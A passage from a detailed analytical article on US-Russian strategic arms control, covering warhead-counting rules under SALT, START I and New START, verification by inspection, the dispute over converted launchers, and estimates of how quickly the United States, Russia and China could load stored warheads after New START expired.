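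Supporters reply that the Soviet Union would otherwise have built many more launchers. During the SALT I negotiations it had been deploying about 200 ICBMs a year, according to FAS's *SALT 1*. The American briefing notes *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) warned that within five years it could have 80 to 85 modern missile submarines with more than 1,000 missiles, whereas the agreement allowed 62 submarines and 950 missiles. Limits on launchers matter more once each launcher holds several warheads. Another 200 silos, each holding an SS-19, would have given the Soviet Union 1,200 more warheads.

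The effect of SALT I on the Soviet buildup is uncertain. Even the briefing notes in favor of the agreement conceded that Moscow might not have intended to build more ICBMs. Podvig's archival figures, which leave out older missiles, show 1,254 Soviet ICBMs in 1970 and 1,293 in 1972, so the rapid expansion had already slowed before the agreement took effect. The submarine limit may have prevented more construction, since it was about a quarter below the 80 to 85 submarines that American officials feared. Their estimate assumed that the Soviet Union would keep building eight or nine a year.

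There is better evidence that SALT II restrained both sides, although the treaty never entered into force. Norris and Cochran record that the United States retired the missile submarine *Sam Rayburn* in 1985 to stay below the ceiling on MIRVed missiles. According to FAS, the Soviet Union had declared 608 MIRVed ICBM launchers when the treaty was signed in 1979. It later added 210 more, reaching 818 without exceeding the limit of 820. The limit may have stopped it there, or the negotiators may have set the limit high enough to fit Soviet plans.

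Kissinger argued in his memoirs, excerpted in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, that delay had weakened the limits. In 1974, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had offered a ceiling of 1,000 MIRVed missiles, which American officials considered intolerably high. SALT II later set the ceiling at 1,200. This supports the view that the failure to limit MIRVs early did more harm than the launcher ceilings.

SALT II also made the maximum size of the Soviet force easier to predict. Some American intelligence projections said the Soviet Union would have up to 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, about what its 1,398 ICBM launchers would have held with ten warheads each. SALT II's limits allowed about 6,700 with the existing types of missile, or about 8,800 if Moscow used its one new type to put ten warheads on every MIRVed ICBM. In 1986 the Soviet Union had about 6,400. The treaty may not account for the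 whole difference between the projection and the actual number, because American intelligence overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles in those years and may have overestimated Moscow's plans for warheads too.

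## Rules for counting warheads

START I, signed in 1991, was the first of these treaties to cap the total number of warheads. It counted every missile of the same type as carrying the same number of warheads. A Trident II submarine missile, for example, counted as eight warheads even if the Navy had mounted only four. New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads on each deployed missile, so a Trident II carrying four counted as four. Pifer (2010), in *New START*, calls the first method type attribution and the second actual-load counting.

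### One force under both rules

Suppose a country has these forces:

- 100 land-based missiles of a type tested with three warheads, each carrying one
- 50 submarine missiles of a type tested with eight warheads, each carrying four
- 10 bombers that can each carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, with all 200 cruise missiles stored at the bombers' base

The country also has 400 spare warheads, exactly enough to fill the empty places on its missiles. The table applies each treaty's rules to this force. For START I, it uses the rule for American bombers with cruise missiles, under which each bomber normally counted as ten warheads. The middle column assumes the country has formally declared lower loads for its missiles, which START I allowed within limits.

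| | START I | START I with declared downloading | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Submarine missiles | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Bombers | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Total counted | 800 | 400 | 310 |
| Missile warheads the country could load beyond that total | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Bomber weapons outside that total | 100 | 100 | 190 |

In every column, the country could physically add 400 warheads to its missiles. Under START I without downloading, the total already includes these warheads, so loading them all would be a lawful reconfiguration that left the total at 800. Under New START, loading them would raise the total from 310 to 710, which would be a breakout if the ceiling were 400.

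The two rules also encourage different cuts. With a ceiling of 310 warheads, the country could keep its whole force under New START's rule. Under START I's rule, it would have to remove 490 warheads from the count, which it could do by keeping the bombers and 70 land-based missiles and retiring all its other missiles. The remaining missiles could hold at most 210 warheads, compared with 700 under New START's rule.

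Negotiators choose a ceiling with the counting rule in mind, so the ceilings of 6,000 and 1,550 are not directly comparable. In July 2009, the United States had more than 5,900 warheads as counted under START I's rules but had deployed about 2,200, according to Pifer. Russia had almost 3,900 under the same rules, while most analysts thought it had deployed 2,600 to 2,700.

Some of the American surplus came from launchers that no longer held nuclear missiles. START I treated a silo as full until its owner destroyed it, which prevented a country from claiming its silos were empty and then refilling them. The United States had removed the last ten-warhead Peacekeeper missiles from 50 silos by 2005 but had not destroyed the silos, so they still added 500 warheads to its total. Four submarines the Navy had converted to carry conventional cruise missiles also counted as if they still held 24 Trident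 missiles each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

### How START I set the numbers

For missiles that existed in 1991, the two governments agreed on a number of warheads for each type and listed it in a shared database. Neither side could test or deploy a missile with more warheads than the number listed for its type. Each could then estimate the other's total by counting launchers, which satellites can see, and multiplying by the listed numbers. This closed the simplest route to breakout, in which a country mounts few warheads, claims a low total and keeps the rest ready to load.

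The *START I Treaty* counted each new type of missile as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles its owner had flight-tested it with. Release maneuvers counted toward that number even if the missile released nothing. If a missile released two re-entry vehicles and performed the maneuvers for releasing four more, it counted as carrying six. A country therefore could not secretly practice releasing a larger load by leaving some of the re-entry vehicles off.

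A country might still have tested a large missile with only one or two warheads, accepted a low count and loaded more later. Negotiators wrote the "40 percent rule" to prevent this. It set a minimum count for most new types:

Minimum count = (40 percent of the missile's throw-weight) ÷ (weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it), rounded down

*Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, an official American commentary on START I, gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and re-entry vehicles of 100 kilograms. Forty percent of 1,100 is 440, and dividing by 100 gives 4.4, so the missile would count as at least four warheads. It would still count as four if its owner had tested it with only one, but would count as six if its owner had tested it with six.

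The rule could slightly undercount warheads. Re-entry vehicles take up about half of a modern missile's throw-weight, and the rest goes to fuel, guidance and the release mechanism. The missile in the example could probably carry five warheads while counting as four. The Soviet Union insisted on the 40 percent figure because some of its less efficient designs might use less than half their throw-weight for re-entry vehicles. Missiles with a fundamentally new design of front section were an exception. They were counted only by the number of warheads they had been tested with, unless the two sides agreed otherwise, and each side could have only two such types.

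START I also capped total throw-weight, an idea American officials had debated in the 1970s. The limit of 3,600 metric tons required the Soviet Union to cut its 6,626 tons by almost half. The United States had 2,361 tons and did not have to cut any.

### Limits on downloading

START I let each side lower the number attributed to some of its existing missiles by removing warheads from them. This reopened the gap between what a missile counted as and what it could carry, so the treaty limited it in several ways:

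- Each side could take at most 1,250 warheads off its total at any one time, about a fifth of the 6,000-warhead ceiling.
- The United States could download the Minuteman III and up to two other types. The Soviet Union could claim credit for its SS-N-18 submarine missile and up to two other types.
- On those other types, a side could remove at most 500 warheads in all, and at most four from any one missile.
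- Neither side could download new types.

The limits applied only to the credit a country could claim for removing warheads. A country could remove more, and the United States did, but the extra removals did not reduce its attributed total.

A downloaded missile can be reloaded quickly if it keeps its old re-entry vehicle platform, the structure at the front of the missile that holds the re-entry vehicles. START I therefore required the United States to destroy the platform of every downloaded Minuteman III and install a new one. For other types, a country had to replace the platform this way only if it had removed more than two warheads from each missile. A missile that went from ten warheads to eight could keep its old platform, with two empty places.

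The requirement to destroy platforms was weaker than it looks, because the treaty did not define "platform". Each country decided for itself what to destroy, and the treaty gave the other side no way to check. If a country could make or store spare platforms, even completely destroying the old one would only have delayed reloading.

For the SS-N-18, the United States relied on Soviet assurances. The two governments had agreed in 1987 to count each missile as carrying seven warheads. In late 1990 Moscow said it had reduced every SS-N-18 to three warheads, destroyed all the seven-warhead platforms and stopped making them. American intelligence could not confirm this. The negotiators accepted the lower number but charged the four warheads removed from each missile against the Soviet allowance of 1,250 removed warheads.

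Another rule closed off a slower route, in which a country would download an old missile to make room under the ceiling and then replace it with a new type that carried more. If a country downloaded one of its other ICBM types to six warheads, it could not deploy any new ICBM that counted as more than six. The same rule applied separately to submarine missiles. (The Minuteman III and SS-N-18 were exempt, so downloading them did not restrict new missiles.)

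### From the Moscow Treaty to New START

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but did not define a deployed warhead. The United States counted the warheads on its missiles and the weapons stored at its bomber bases. Russia counted no bomber weapons, because none were on the aircraft. The treaty had no verification measures of its own, and the two sides had to report their totals only once, on December 31, 2012. New START replaced it almost two years earlier. The Moscow Treaty did little to restrain breakout capacity, because it did not limit missiles or launchers and it allowed countries to store the warheads they removed.

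New START kept the Moscow Treaty's emphasis on warheads actually deployed, but gave both sides the same rule for counting those on missiles. Each re-entry vehicle on a deployed missile counted as one warhead, even if it carried a conventional explosive. Decoys and ballast did not count, and inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that they were not nuclear. Two missiles of the same type could have different warhead counts, and a missile's count could change while the treaty was in force.

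This suited the United States because the Navy put different numbers of warheads on its Trident missiles, and START I's rule counted every missile as full. It also let the United States meet the new ceiling mainly by taking warheads off missiles. The empty places remained, and a military planner would next ask how many of them the United States could fill.

New START left open some routes to breakout that START I had narrowed. It set no limit on downloading and, unlike START I, did not stop a country from putting several warheads on an existing type of single-warhead missile. It relied mainly on inspections to guard against hidden increases. Its ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers covered empty launchers, but not unused warhead positions on missiles already in their launchers.

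Under the rule of counting actual loads, Russia's declared total rose to 1,796 warheads in September 2016, then fell to 1,444 by the February 2018 deadline. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that Russia had needed to reduce the normal load on some missiles to get under the ceiling, so the treaty did constrain it. But the reduction also left empty places that Russia could later refill.

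### Why a bomber counted as one warhead

Both START treaties used attribution for bombers. START I counted an American bomber equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20. A Soviet one counted as eight, although it could carry up to 16. These rules applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind, so they could leave 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet weapons outside the totals. Each additional bomber counted as the maximum number of cruise missiles its type was equipped to carry. Bombers that carried only gravity bombs and short-range missiles counted as one each, even if they could carry 16 or more weapons.

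American negotiators had long wanted bombers to count as carrying fewer warheads than they could actually carry. A bomber takes hours to reach its target, its crew can turn back, and it has to get past air defenses that the treaties did not limit. Washington therefore considered bombers less useful than missiles for a surprise attack and thought arms control should favor bombers.

New START counted every deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the commentary that the US government prepared for the Senate, explains that neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so the rule for missiles would have counted each bomber as zero. The commentary also repeats the older argument that bombers are stabilizing because they are too slow for a first strike.

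According to Kristensen's March 2010 analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, American officials also said that the United States had wanted to count actual bomber weapons, but Russia would not let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. These reasons explain why the negotiators counted a fixed number of warheads per bomber, but not why that number had to be one. Kristensen asked why they had not chosen 10, as in START I, or 12, roughly the middle of what American and Russian bombers could carry.

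The choice made a large difference to the totals. Kristensen applied the new rule to the forces of 2010:

| | Estimated deployed warheads | Total under New START's rule | Left uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 |
| Russia | 2,600 | 1,740 | 860 |

Kristensen estimated that the uncounted weapons outnumbered the combined arsenals of all the other nuclear-armed countries at the time. The rule also left more room for missile warheads. If a base had 20 bombers and 200 weapons, counting each weapon would use 200 places under the ceiling. New START's rule used only 20, so the country could put 180 more warheads on missiles. The rule removed an incentive to store weapons away from bomber bases, too. The United States had lowered its count under the Moscow Treaty by moving many bombs and cruise missiles to central storage, but such a move did not affect the count under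 New START.

The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* went too far in arguing that, because of such gaps, the treaty put no real limit on Russian strategic warheads. Missile warheads still counted one by one, and the ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers limited how many bombers Russia could deploy. But the assessment was right that the 1,550 figure did not limit bomber weapons. It also called the bomber rule more permissive than the Moscow Treaty's, which is true of how the United States counted warheads under that treaty but not of how Russia did.

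### The dispute over converted tubes and bombers

Under New START, a country could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it instead of destroying it. The conversion had to make a launcher "incapable" of launching ballistic missiles, or a bomber incapable of using nuclear weapons. Under START I, the Navy would have had to cut the whole missile section out of a submarine to remove its tubes from the count. New START's simpler conversions saved money, but they may also be cheaper to reverse.

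The Navy disabled four missile tubes on each Ohio-class submarine, 56 in all, by removing the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube and bolting the covers shut. The Air Force converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Kristensen (2017) reported in *New START Data* that the United States had just reached the ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers, partly through these conversions. If the 97 converted tubes and bombers had still counted, the total would have been 897.

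Russia objected publicly in February 2018. Its Foreign Ministry said the United States had reached the ceiling partly by "unilaterally excluding" these tubes and bombers, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. Russia considered the conversions reversible and said it could not confirm that they had made the tubes and bombers unusable for nuclear weapons. It also complained that the United States had stopped counting four training silos after renaming them.

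Washington replied that New START did not require conversions to be irreversible. A tube had to be incapable of launching a missile while the treaty was in force, and Russian inspectors could check that it stayed that way. A country that developed its own conversion method had to demonstrate it on request, but did not have to delay using it or change it if the other side objected.

Russia had one good legal argument, which was that the treaty required the other side to be able to confirm the result of a conversion, and Russia said it could not. The treaty did not explain what should happen if one side found a demonstration unconvincing. On balance, the American reading fits the text better, because the negotiators chose the word "incapable" and did not require the permanent destruction of converted items. But the Russian complaint is sound as an argument about breakout, because the protection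 Washington offered was inspection under the treaty, which would end when the treaty did. A reversible tube could then become part of the American reserve.

Russian officials had wanted a solution before extending New START, but they agreed to the extension in 2021 without one. Russia raised the issue again that May (The New Daily, 2021). In February 2023, the month Russia suspended its participation, its Foreign Ministry still called the exclusions illegitimate (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2023). *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) lists problems with the treaty's implementation among the reasons for the suspension.

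### Why counting actual loads requires inspections

Satellites cannot see the warheads inside a missile, so both START treaties relied on inspectors. Under START I, inspectors checked individual missiles to make sure that none carried more warheads than the number attributed to it. The total was calculated by multiplying the number of missiles of each type by the attributed number. Under New START, each country declared its total, and inspectors checked that the declaration was accurate. New START was the first treaty to provide for directly counting the warheads on a missile, according to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026).

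Each side could carry out ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile or submarine base, an inspection went as follows:

1. The hosts told the inspectors how many re-entry vehicles each deployed missile at the base carried.
2. The inspectors chose one missile.
3. The hosts opened it for viewing. They could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, but the covers had to let the inspectors count them.
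4. The inspectors compared the number with the declaration for that missile.

The hosts had to declare the warhead numbers before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose, so an extra warhead on that missile would show that the declaration was false.

Such sampling is better at catching large violations than small ones. Suppose inspectors choose one missile at random from a force of 150, ten times a year. If the country has secretly overloaded 15 missiles, the chance of finding at least one within a year is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it has overloaded only two, the chance is about 13 percent. These figures are illustrative, since real inspectors could choose only among the missiles at the base they were visiting, but they show why inspections could deter a large secret increase without guaranteeing an exact count.

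Inspectors could also use the declarations each side made twice a year, which gave its total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. Each side also had to report within days when a missile moved into or out of its launcher. If the Navy unloaded a submarine's missiles for a long overhaul, for example, the notifications would indicate that the number of deployed warheads had fallen. The two countries had exchanged 19,852 notifications by April 2020.

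In New START's first nine years, each side carried out all 18 inspections it was allowed per year, including those at storage sites and other facilities. The pandemic stopped inspections in the spring of 2020, but Russia kept supplying data and notifications, and the State Department certified that it had complied with the treaty that year. The department found that Russia violated the treaty from 2022 by refusing to allow inspections or hold meetings of the consultative commission. Russia stopped supplying data and notifications in February 2023. The United States responded by withholding its own notifications from June, so Russia had less information about American forces too.

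In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the 1,550-warhead limit throughout 2024. Russia had been close to the limit in its last declaration, so even a modest increase could have put it over. The department had "high confidence" that there had been no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, but thought Russia might have gone slightly over at times. It did not find that Russia's violations threatened American national security.

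These judgments are consistent with what intelligence agencies can detect from a distance. A large increase would probably involve many missiles, crews and warhead shipments, whereas a few extra warheads on one submarine might leave no visible sign. In 2026 the department went further, judging that Russia had likely exceeded the limits more than once.

Type attribution would have been less affected by the loss of inspections. The United States could still have counted Russian launchers by satellite and multiplied by the agreed numbers to get an upper limit. That limit would have been valid only if Russia loaded no missile beyond its attributed number, a particular concern for downloaded types such as the SS-N-18. New START's counting method had no comparable fallback. The State Department acknowledged that full inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number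 of Russian warheads in 2024, but they would have given the United States a declared total and up to ten missiles a year on which to check it.

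## How many warheads could be added, and how fast

The United States could raise its deployed strategic force from about 1,670 warheads to roughly 3,500 with warheads it already has. Russia could go from about 1,800 to 2,600. Both countries could move bomber weapons within days or weeks, but they would need months to load their submarines fully and probably years to load all their land-based missiles.

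Most of these numbers come from researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* (Korda 2023) projected how far each leg of the two triads could grow without New START. The team has since updated its estimates in the Nuclear Notebook, its series in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The table compares the projection with the latest figures. Weapons at bomber bases count as deployed, so only those in central storage could be added.

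| Force | Deployed in 2026 | Maximum projected in 2023 | Latest maximum | Could be added | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US land-based missiles | 400 | 950 | 800 | 400 | Several years |
| US submarines | 970 | 1,920 | 1,920 | 950 | About six months |
| US bombers | 300 | Nearly 700 | 780 | 480 | Weeks |
| **US total** | **1,670** | **About 3,570** | **3,500** | **1,830** | |
| Russian land-based missiles | 892 | 1,197 | 1,092 | 200 | Up to several years |
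| Russian submarines | 704 | 832 | 928 | 224 | Months |
| Russian bombers | 200 | Nearly 600 | 586 | 386 | Days to weeks |
| **Russian total** | **1,796** | **About 2,630** | **2,606** | **810** | |

The latest maximums leave out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, about 1,340 in the United States and 1,020 in Russia. Reaching them would also require each country to deploy every strategic warhead in its reserve, leaving it no spares.

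### The American estimate

Korda reached 950 for the land-based force by counting places for warheads:

- 200 missiles that can carry only one warhead: 200
- 200 missiles with three warheads each: 600
- 50 "warm" silos, refilled with missiles carrying three warheads each: 150

The number of available warheads sets a tighter limit. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States has at most 800 warheads for these missiles, half of them already deployed. The Federation of American Scientists accordingly lowered its maximum to 800 in February 2026. The 400 missiles now in silos could carry all 800, with one on each of 200 missiles and three on each of the other 200. Refilling the 50 empty silos would therefore spread the same warheads over more missiles without increasing the total.

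The Federation's articles of 2023 and February 2026 say that about half the missiles can carry three warheads because they use the Mk21A re-entry vehicle. This seems to be a mistake for the older Mk12A, which holds the W78 warhead and is the vehicle named in the Notebook. The Mk21A is still in development for the Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman III, and the Air Force expects the first deliveries in fiscal year 2032.

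For submarines, the maximum of 1,920 warheads assumes 12 boats with 20 missiles each and eight warheads per missile. Korda assumed that a few of the Navy's 14 boats would be in maintenance, but the Navy finished its last reactor refueling in February 2023, so all 14 could be available until the first one retires in 2027. Together they could carry 2,240 warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the Navy has at most 1,920 for them, and perhaps slightly fewer.

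The Navy would also have a reason to stop well short of the maximum of eight warheads on every missile, because war planners want submarine crews to be able to fire a missile with only one or two. The Federation therefore considers an increase of 400 to 500 warheads more realistic than the 800 to 900 it thinks possible in theory.

Reopening the four disabled tubes on each submarine would make room for 56 more missiles and 448 warheads. Korda left these out of the total because the Navy will soon start replacing the submarines. Under the current storage estimate, reopening the tubes would not raise the maximum anyway, because the Navy would have no warheads left to put in them. But with missiles in all 336 tubes, the Navy could deploy its whole reserve and still keep some missiles lightly loaded, because 1,920 warheads would average fewer than six per missile.

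Bombers have more places than weapons too. Knox estimates that the Air Force has 280 bombs for its B-2s and 500 cruise missiles for its B-52s. The 42 B-52s with nuclear missions could carry 840 cruise missiles. Another 30 B-52s carry only conventional weapons, and restoring their nuclear role would create 600 more places but no more cruise missiles. (The Federation puts the total for both types of bomber slightly higher than Knox, at up to 800 weapons.)

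American capacity will probably shrink over the next decade. The United States plans to retire several hundred of its reserve warheads before 2030. The Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines will have 16 tubes each, or 192 in all, compared with 280 usable tubes today. At eight warheads per missile, the new submarines could carry 1,536 warheads. The Sentinel land-based missile may be able to carry two warheads. If so, 400 of them could hold 800, the same as the current land-based force at its maximum.

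### The Russian estimate

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, write that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent. They take this figure from their 2023 work, and it is close to the increase of about 57 percent that Korda's projection implies. The table they published with the article, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), supports a smaller increase of 45 percent, with 810 warheads added to 1,796.

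The main change is in the estimate for Russia's land-based missiles. Korda's projection had room for 363 more warheads on them, and the Federation still gave a figure of about 400 in February 2026. The new table has room for only 200, all on the aging SS-18. Russia has about 40 SS-18s that can carry ten warheads each, and the Federation's researchers think Russia cut the load to five to comply with New START. They count every other type of land-based missile as fully loaded.

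Russia first deployed this version of the SS-18 in 1988, and its replacement, the Sarmat, is years late. By March 2026 Russia had emptied six SS-18 silos for the Sarmat but had apparently not put any Sarmats on duty. On May 12 it announced a successful test flight, the first known since April 2022. The Sarmat could eventually fill up to 46 silos, with up to ten warheads on each missile. If the SS-18s wear out before Sarmats replace them, Russia could lose most of its upload capacity on land.

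The estimate depends on how many warheads the Yars, Russia's most numerous land-based missile, can carry. The Federation's researchers put the maximum at three. Grajewski reports that Western analysts think it can carry six, and that Russia usually deployed it with three or four. Russia has 204 of these missiles, so adding one warhead to each would take 204 more warheads. Russia may have none to spare, because US Strategic Command estimated in March 2026 that it has 2,600 warheads for its strategic forces, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook. The Federation's table already assigns 2,606 to existing missiles and bombers.

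The same limit applies to Grajewski's figure of more than 500 extra warheads, since the table shows only 424 spare missile warheads. Russia would have to make the rest or bring back retired ones.

The estimate assumes that two of Russia's 13 ballistic missile submarines are in overhaul. Seven of the remaining 11 are Borei-class boats with 16 Bulava missiles each. The Federation's researchers think each Bulava carries four warheads and could carry six, which leaves room for 224 more (7 × 16 × 2). They assume the missiles on the four older boats are full. A footnote in the table gives Russia's total supply of submarine warheads as 704, all deployed, which would leave none to add. But the table's totals include 928 submarine warheads and match Strategic Command's estimate, so the higher number is more likely.

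Russia's bombers could carry about 586 weapons, assuming 54 of the 60 aircraft are operational. About 200 of these weapons are at bomber bases, and the rest are in central storage.

According to Knox, some analysts think Russia could add thousands more warheads than these estimates allow, because it is secretive and can produce warheads faster than the United States. Strategic Command's figure, itself an estimate, is evidence against a hidden reserve that large. Production could matter more over time. Grajewski puts Russia's routine output in the low hundreds of warheads a year and thinks missiles are the tighter limit. The Votkinsk plant, which builds the Yars and the Bulava, also makes the short-range Iskander missiles that Russia fires at Ukraine. It has raised Iskander output from about 72 a year before the war to an estimated 500 to 600, and Iskander production competes with the Yars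 for propellant, casings and quality control.

Counting missiles alone, the United States could add about three times as many warheads as Russia, 1,350 against 424. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate in February 2026 of a "rapid upload campaign" by Russia, according to The War Zone's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. Current estimates suggest that Russia would soon run short of warheads for such a campaign, unless it has more in storage than American intelligence believes.

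### Why bombers take weeks and silos take years

How long it takes to add warheads depends mostly on where the work takes place. Bomber weapons are already at or near a few air bases. Submarines have to return to one of two ports. Land-based missiles stay in 400 silos spread over five states, so crews have to take the warheads to them.

The Air Force took its bombers off alert in 1992 and put their weapons in storage. Crews could load the roughly 300 weapons already at the bases within days or weeks. The other 480 are in an underground complex at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, and special trucks would carry them to the bomber bases. Knox expects the whole transfer to take a matter of weeks. A shortage of storage space could slow this, since Barksdale in Louisiana, one of the three nuclear bomber bases, is still waiting for its own nuclear storage.

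The Air Force might move the weapons to the bases without loading them onto aircraft. Keeping live weapons on aircraft would expose them to accidents and terrorist attacks, and crews could load them quickly in a crisis.

**Submarines.** The Navy loads warheads onto its submarines in port, at Bangor in Washington State or Kings Bay in Georgia. It usually has eight to ten submarines at sea. Patrols last 77 days on average, though one in 2014 lasted 140. Calling all the submarines back at once would speed up the work but leave few at sea to retaliate, so the Navy would probably load each one when it returned on schedule.

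Knox's estimate of six months for the whole fleet is consistent with how often the submarines patrol. The 14 submarines make 30 to 36 patrols a year, so each one starts a new patrol about every five months, and most of the fleet would pass through port within half a year. A long repair or a shortage of trained crews would make it take longer.

To add warheads to a Minuteman III, crews would have to bring the warheads to the silo under guard, open the silo and rebuild the front of the missile. Some missiles would also need a different "bus", the section that holds several warheads and releases them one by one. In 2023 Korda thought the job would probably take months, but Knox now expects it to take several years because the Air Force lacks the workforce and facilities. If 200 missiles took three years, crews would finish five or six a month.

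The work would also compete with the Sentinel program. The Air Force plans to rebuild all 450 silos, which will take ten months or more each, while it keeps the old missiles running. It already tests fewer Minuteman IIIs than it used to, to save missiles and parts. In 2025 it closed the first silo for Sentinel construction, most likely one of the empty "warm" ones, which would reduce the number it could refill.

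Uploading may take longer if stored warheads need major repairs before they can go back on missiles. Only one American plant, Pantex in Texas, assembles and takes apart nuclear warheads, so the repairs would have to share the plant with new production and dismantlement. The upload estimates do not include time for such repairs.

The order is the same for Russia. Kristensen and colleagues think it could arm its bombers within hours or days, load its submarines in months and change the warheads on its land-based missiles over several years. If only the 40 SS-18s have room for more warheads, the work on land might go faster, since those missiles are at just two bases. But Russia has been slow at related work, putting only about two new Yars missiles a year into rebuilt silos at its Kozelsk missile field.

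Within six months of a decision, the United States could add 480 weapons at its bomber bases and 400 to 500 warheads on its submarines, bringing its deployed force to between 2,550 and 2,650. The submarine figure assumes less than a full load, which is more realistic. Russia could reach about 2,400 in the same period if it filled its bomber bases and submarines. Most of the increase on land-based missiles would come later.

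### What the two countries have done since February 2026

Neither the United States nor Russia has announced that it has loaded more warheads since New START expired. The United States has kept the option open and taken some steps that would make loading them easier, while Russia has promised restraint.

President Trump called New START "badly negotiated" on the day it expired and asked for a better treaty. He also turned down Putin's offer to extend the limits for one year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). A US statement quoted in *After New START America weighs a new nuclear strategy* said the country could draw on its stored weapons "if directed by the President", but the statement does not show that Trump has ordered an upload.

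The Air Force command in charge of bombers and land-based missiles said in February that it could return the conventional B-52s to nuclear missions if asked, according to Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*. Congress authorized this in December 2024 but did not require it. Converting the bombers would mostly mean reversing small changes to each aircraft. Technicians had removed a switch that enables nuclear weapons, taken out cable connectors and capped wires. An official in the B-52 program called the reversal "relatively easy" in 2024, though others have disputed the cost.

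On March 3 the Air Force test-launched a Minuteman III with two re-entry vehicles, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026). It also flew such tests under New START, so the launch does not show that the Air Force has added warheads to missiles in silos.

In July 2025, Congress also provided $62 million for work on the disabled submarine tubes and allowed the work to begin after March 1, 2026. The Federation expects reopening them to take at least several months, possibly years, and to meet strong opposition inside the government. Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, still counted 20 working tubes per submarine in October 2026, so the money has probably not yet produced any usable tubes.

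Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026), a brief item from February 10, is the clearest report of a change to deployed forces. It reports that the Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines, but it gives no numbers and wrongly calls the missiles ICBMs. If the report is right, the Navy may simply have filled some of the roughly 60 usable tubes that were empty when the State Department last published figures. The added missiles would bring more warheads to sea, but the Navy was below New START's limits and could have added some of them under the treaty too.

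Russian officials said their country would stay within New START's central limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Putin has said he will consider in 2027 whether to continue. Outsiders can no longer check this promise closely. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russian missiles carry 1,596 warheads, slightly above the old ceiling of 1,550 even without counting bombers. The difference is too small to show that Russia has exceeded the limit, because the estimate depends on assumptions about how many warheads each type of missile carries.

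The Federation's estimate of Russia's deployed warheads also rose, from 1,718 in 2025 to 1,796 in 2026. The increase is not good evidence that Russia added warheads after the treaty expired. Kristensen and Korda made a similar revision in their figures for January 2026, a month before the expiry, and attributed it largely to a reassessment of what Russia had already deployed.

### China's unfilled silos

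China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, according to Kristensen and Korda, but many of them appear to be empty. The Pentagon estimated in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. If each field has about 120 silos, as Admiral Richard told the Senate in 2022, up to 260 were empty. Grajewski's lower count of nearly 230 new silos in China's western provinces would leave about 130 empty.

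China also keeps most of its warheads apart from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had about 620 warheads in January 2026 and may have deployed up to 34 of them. In principle, it could greatly increase its deployed force by mounting warheads it already has. The size of the increase would depend on how many fit the missiles now in service, and public estimates of that number are much less reliable for China than for the United States.

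Filling the silos would take longer, because China would first have to build missiles for them. It would probably need more warheads too. The Pentagon thinks China may have up to 1,000 by 2030, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. China would have to add about 95 a year to get there from 620. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it added about 20 in 2025.

China could fill every silo without exceeding any ceiling, and it could expand faster because the silos are already built. A rival that saw construction begin on a new silo field would have years of warning before the missiles were ready. With the existing fields, the rival would have to watch for missile deliveries instead, and it could not tell from the number of silos how many missiles China planned to put in them.

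## Whether breakout capacity threatens stability

Specialists distinguish two kinds of stability. Crisis stability exists when neither side would gain by striking first, even if both think war is close. Arms-race stability exists when neither side feels pressure to build more weapons because of what the other has or could soon have. Breakout capacity might weaken crisis stability by giving one side a sudden advantage in a confrontation. It might weaken arms-race stability by making each side plan against the warheads its rival could load instead of those its rival has deployed.

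In *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling used the outbreak of the First World War to explain how a crisis becomes unstable. Railroads and army reserves let the European powers mobilize quickly in 1914, but a country that had started to mobilize could not easily or safely stop. Schelling thought the most dangerous confrontation was one in which each side expected to win by moving first and to lose by waiting. Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) quotes the passage.

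The argument that breakout capacity is dangerous applies this reasoning to stored warheads. It has three premises:

1. A country could load its stored warheads before its rival could respond.
2. The added warheads would give it an advantage it could use, such as the ability to destroy most of the rival's weapons in a first strike.
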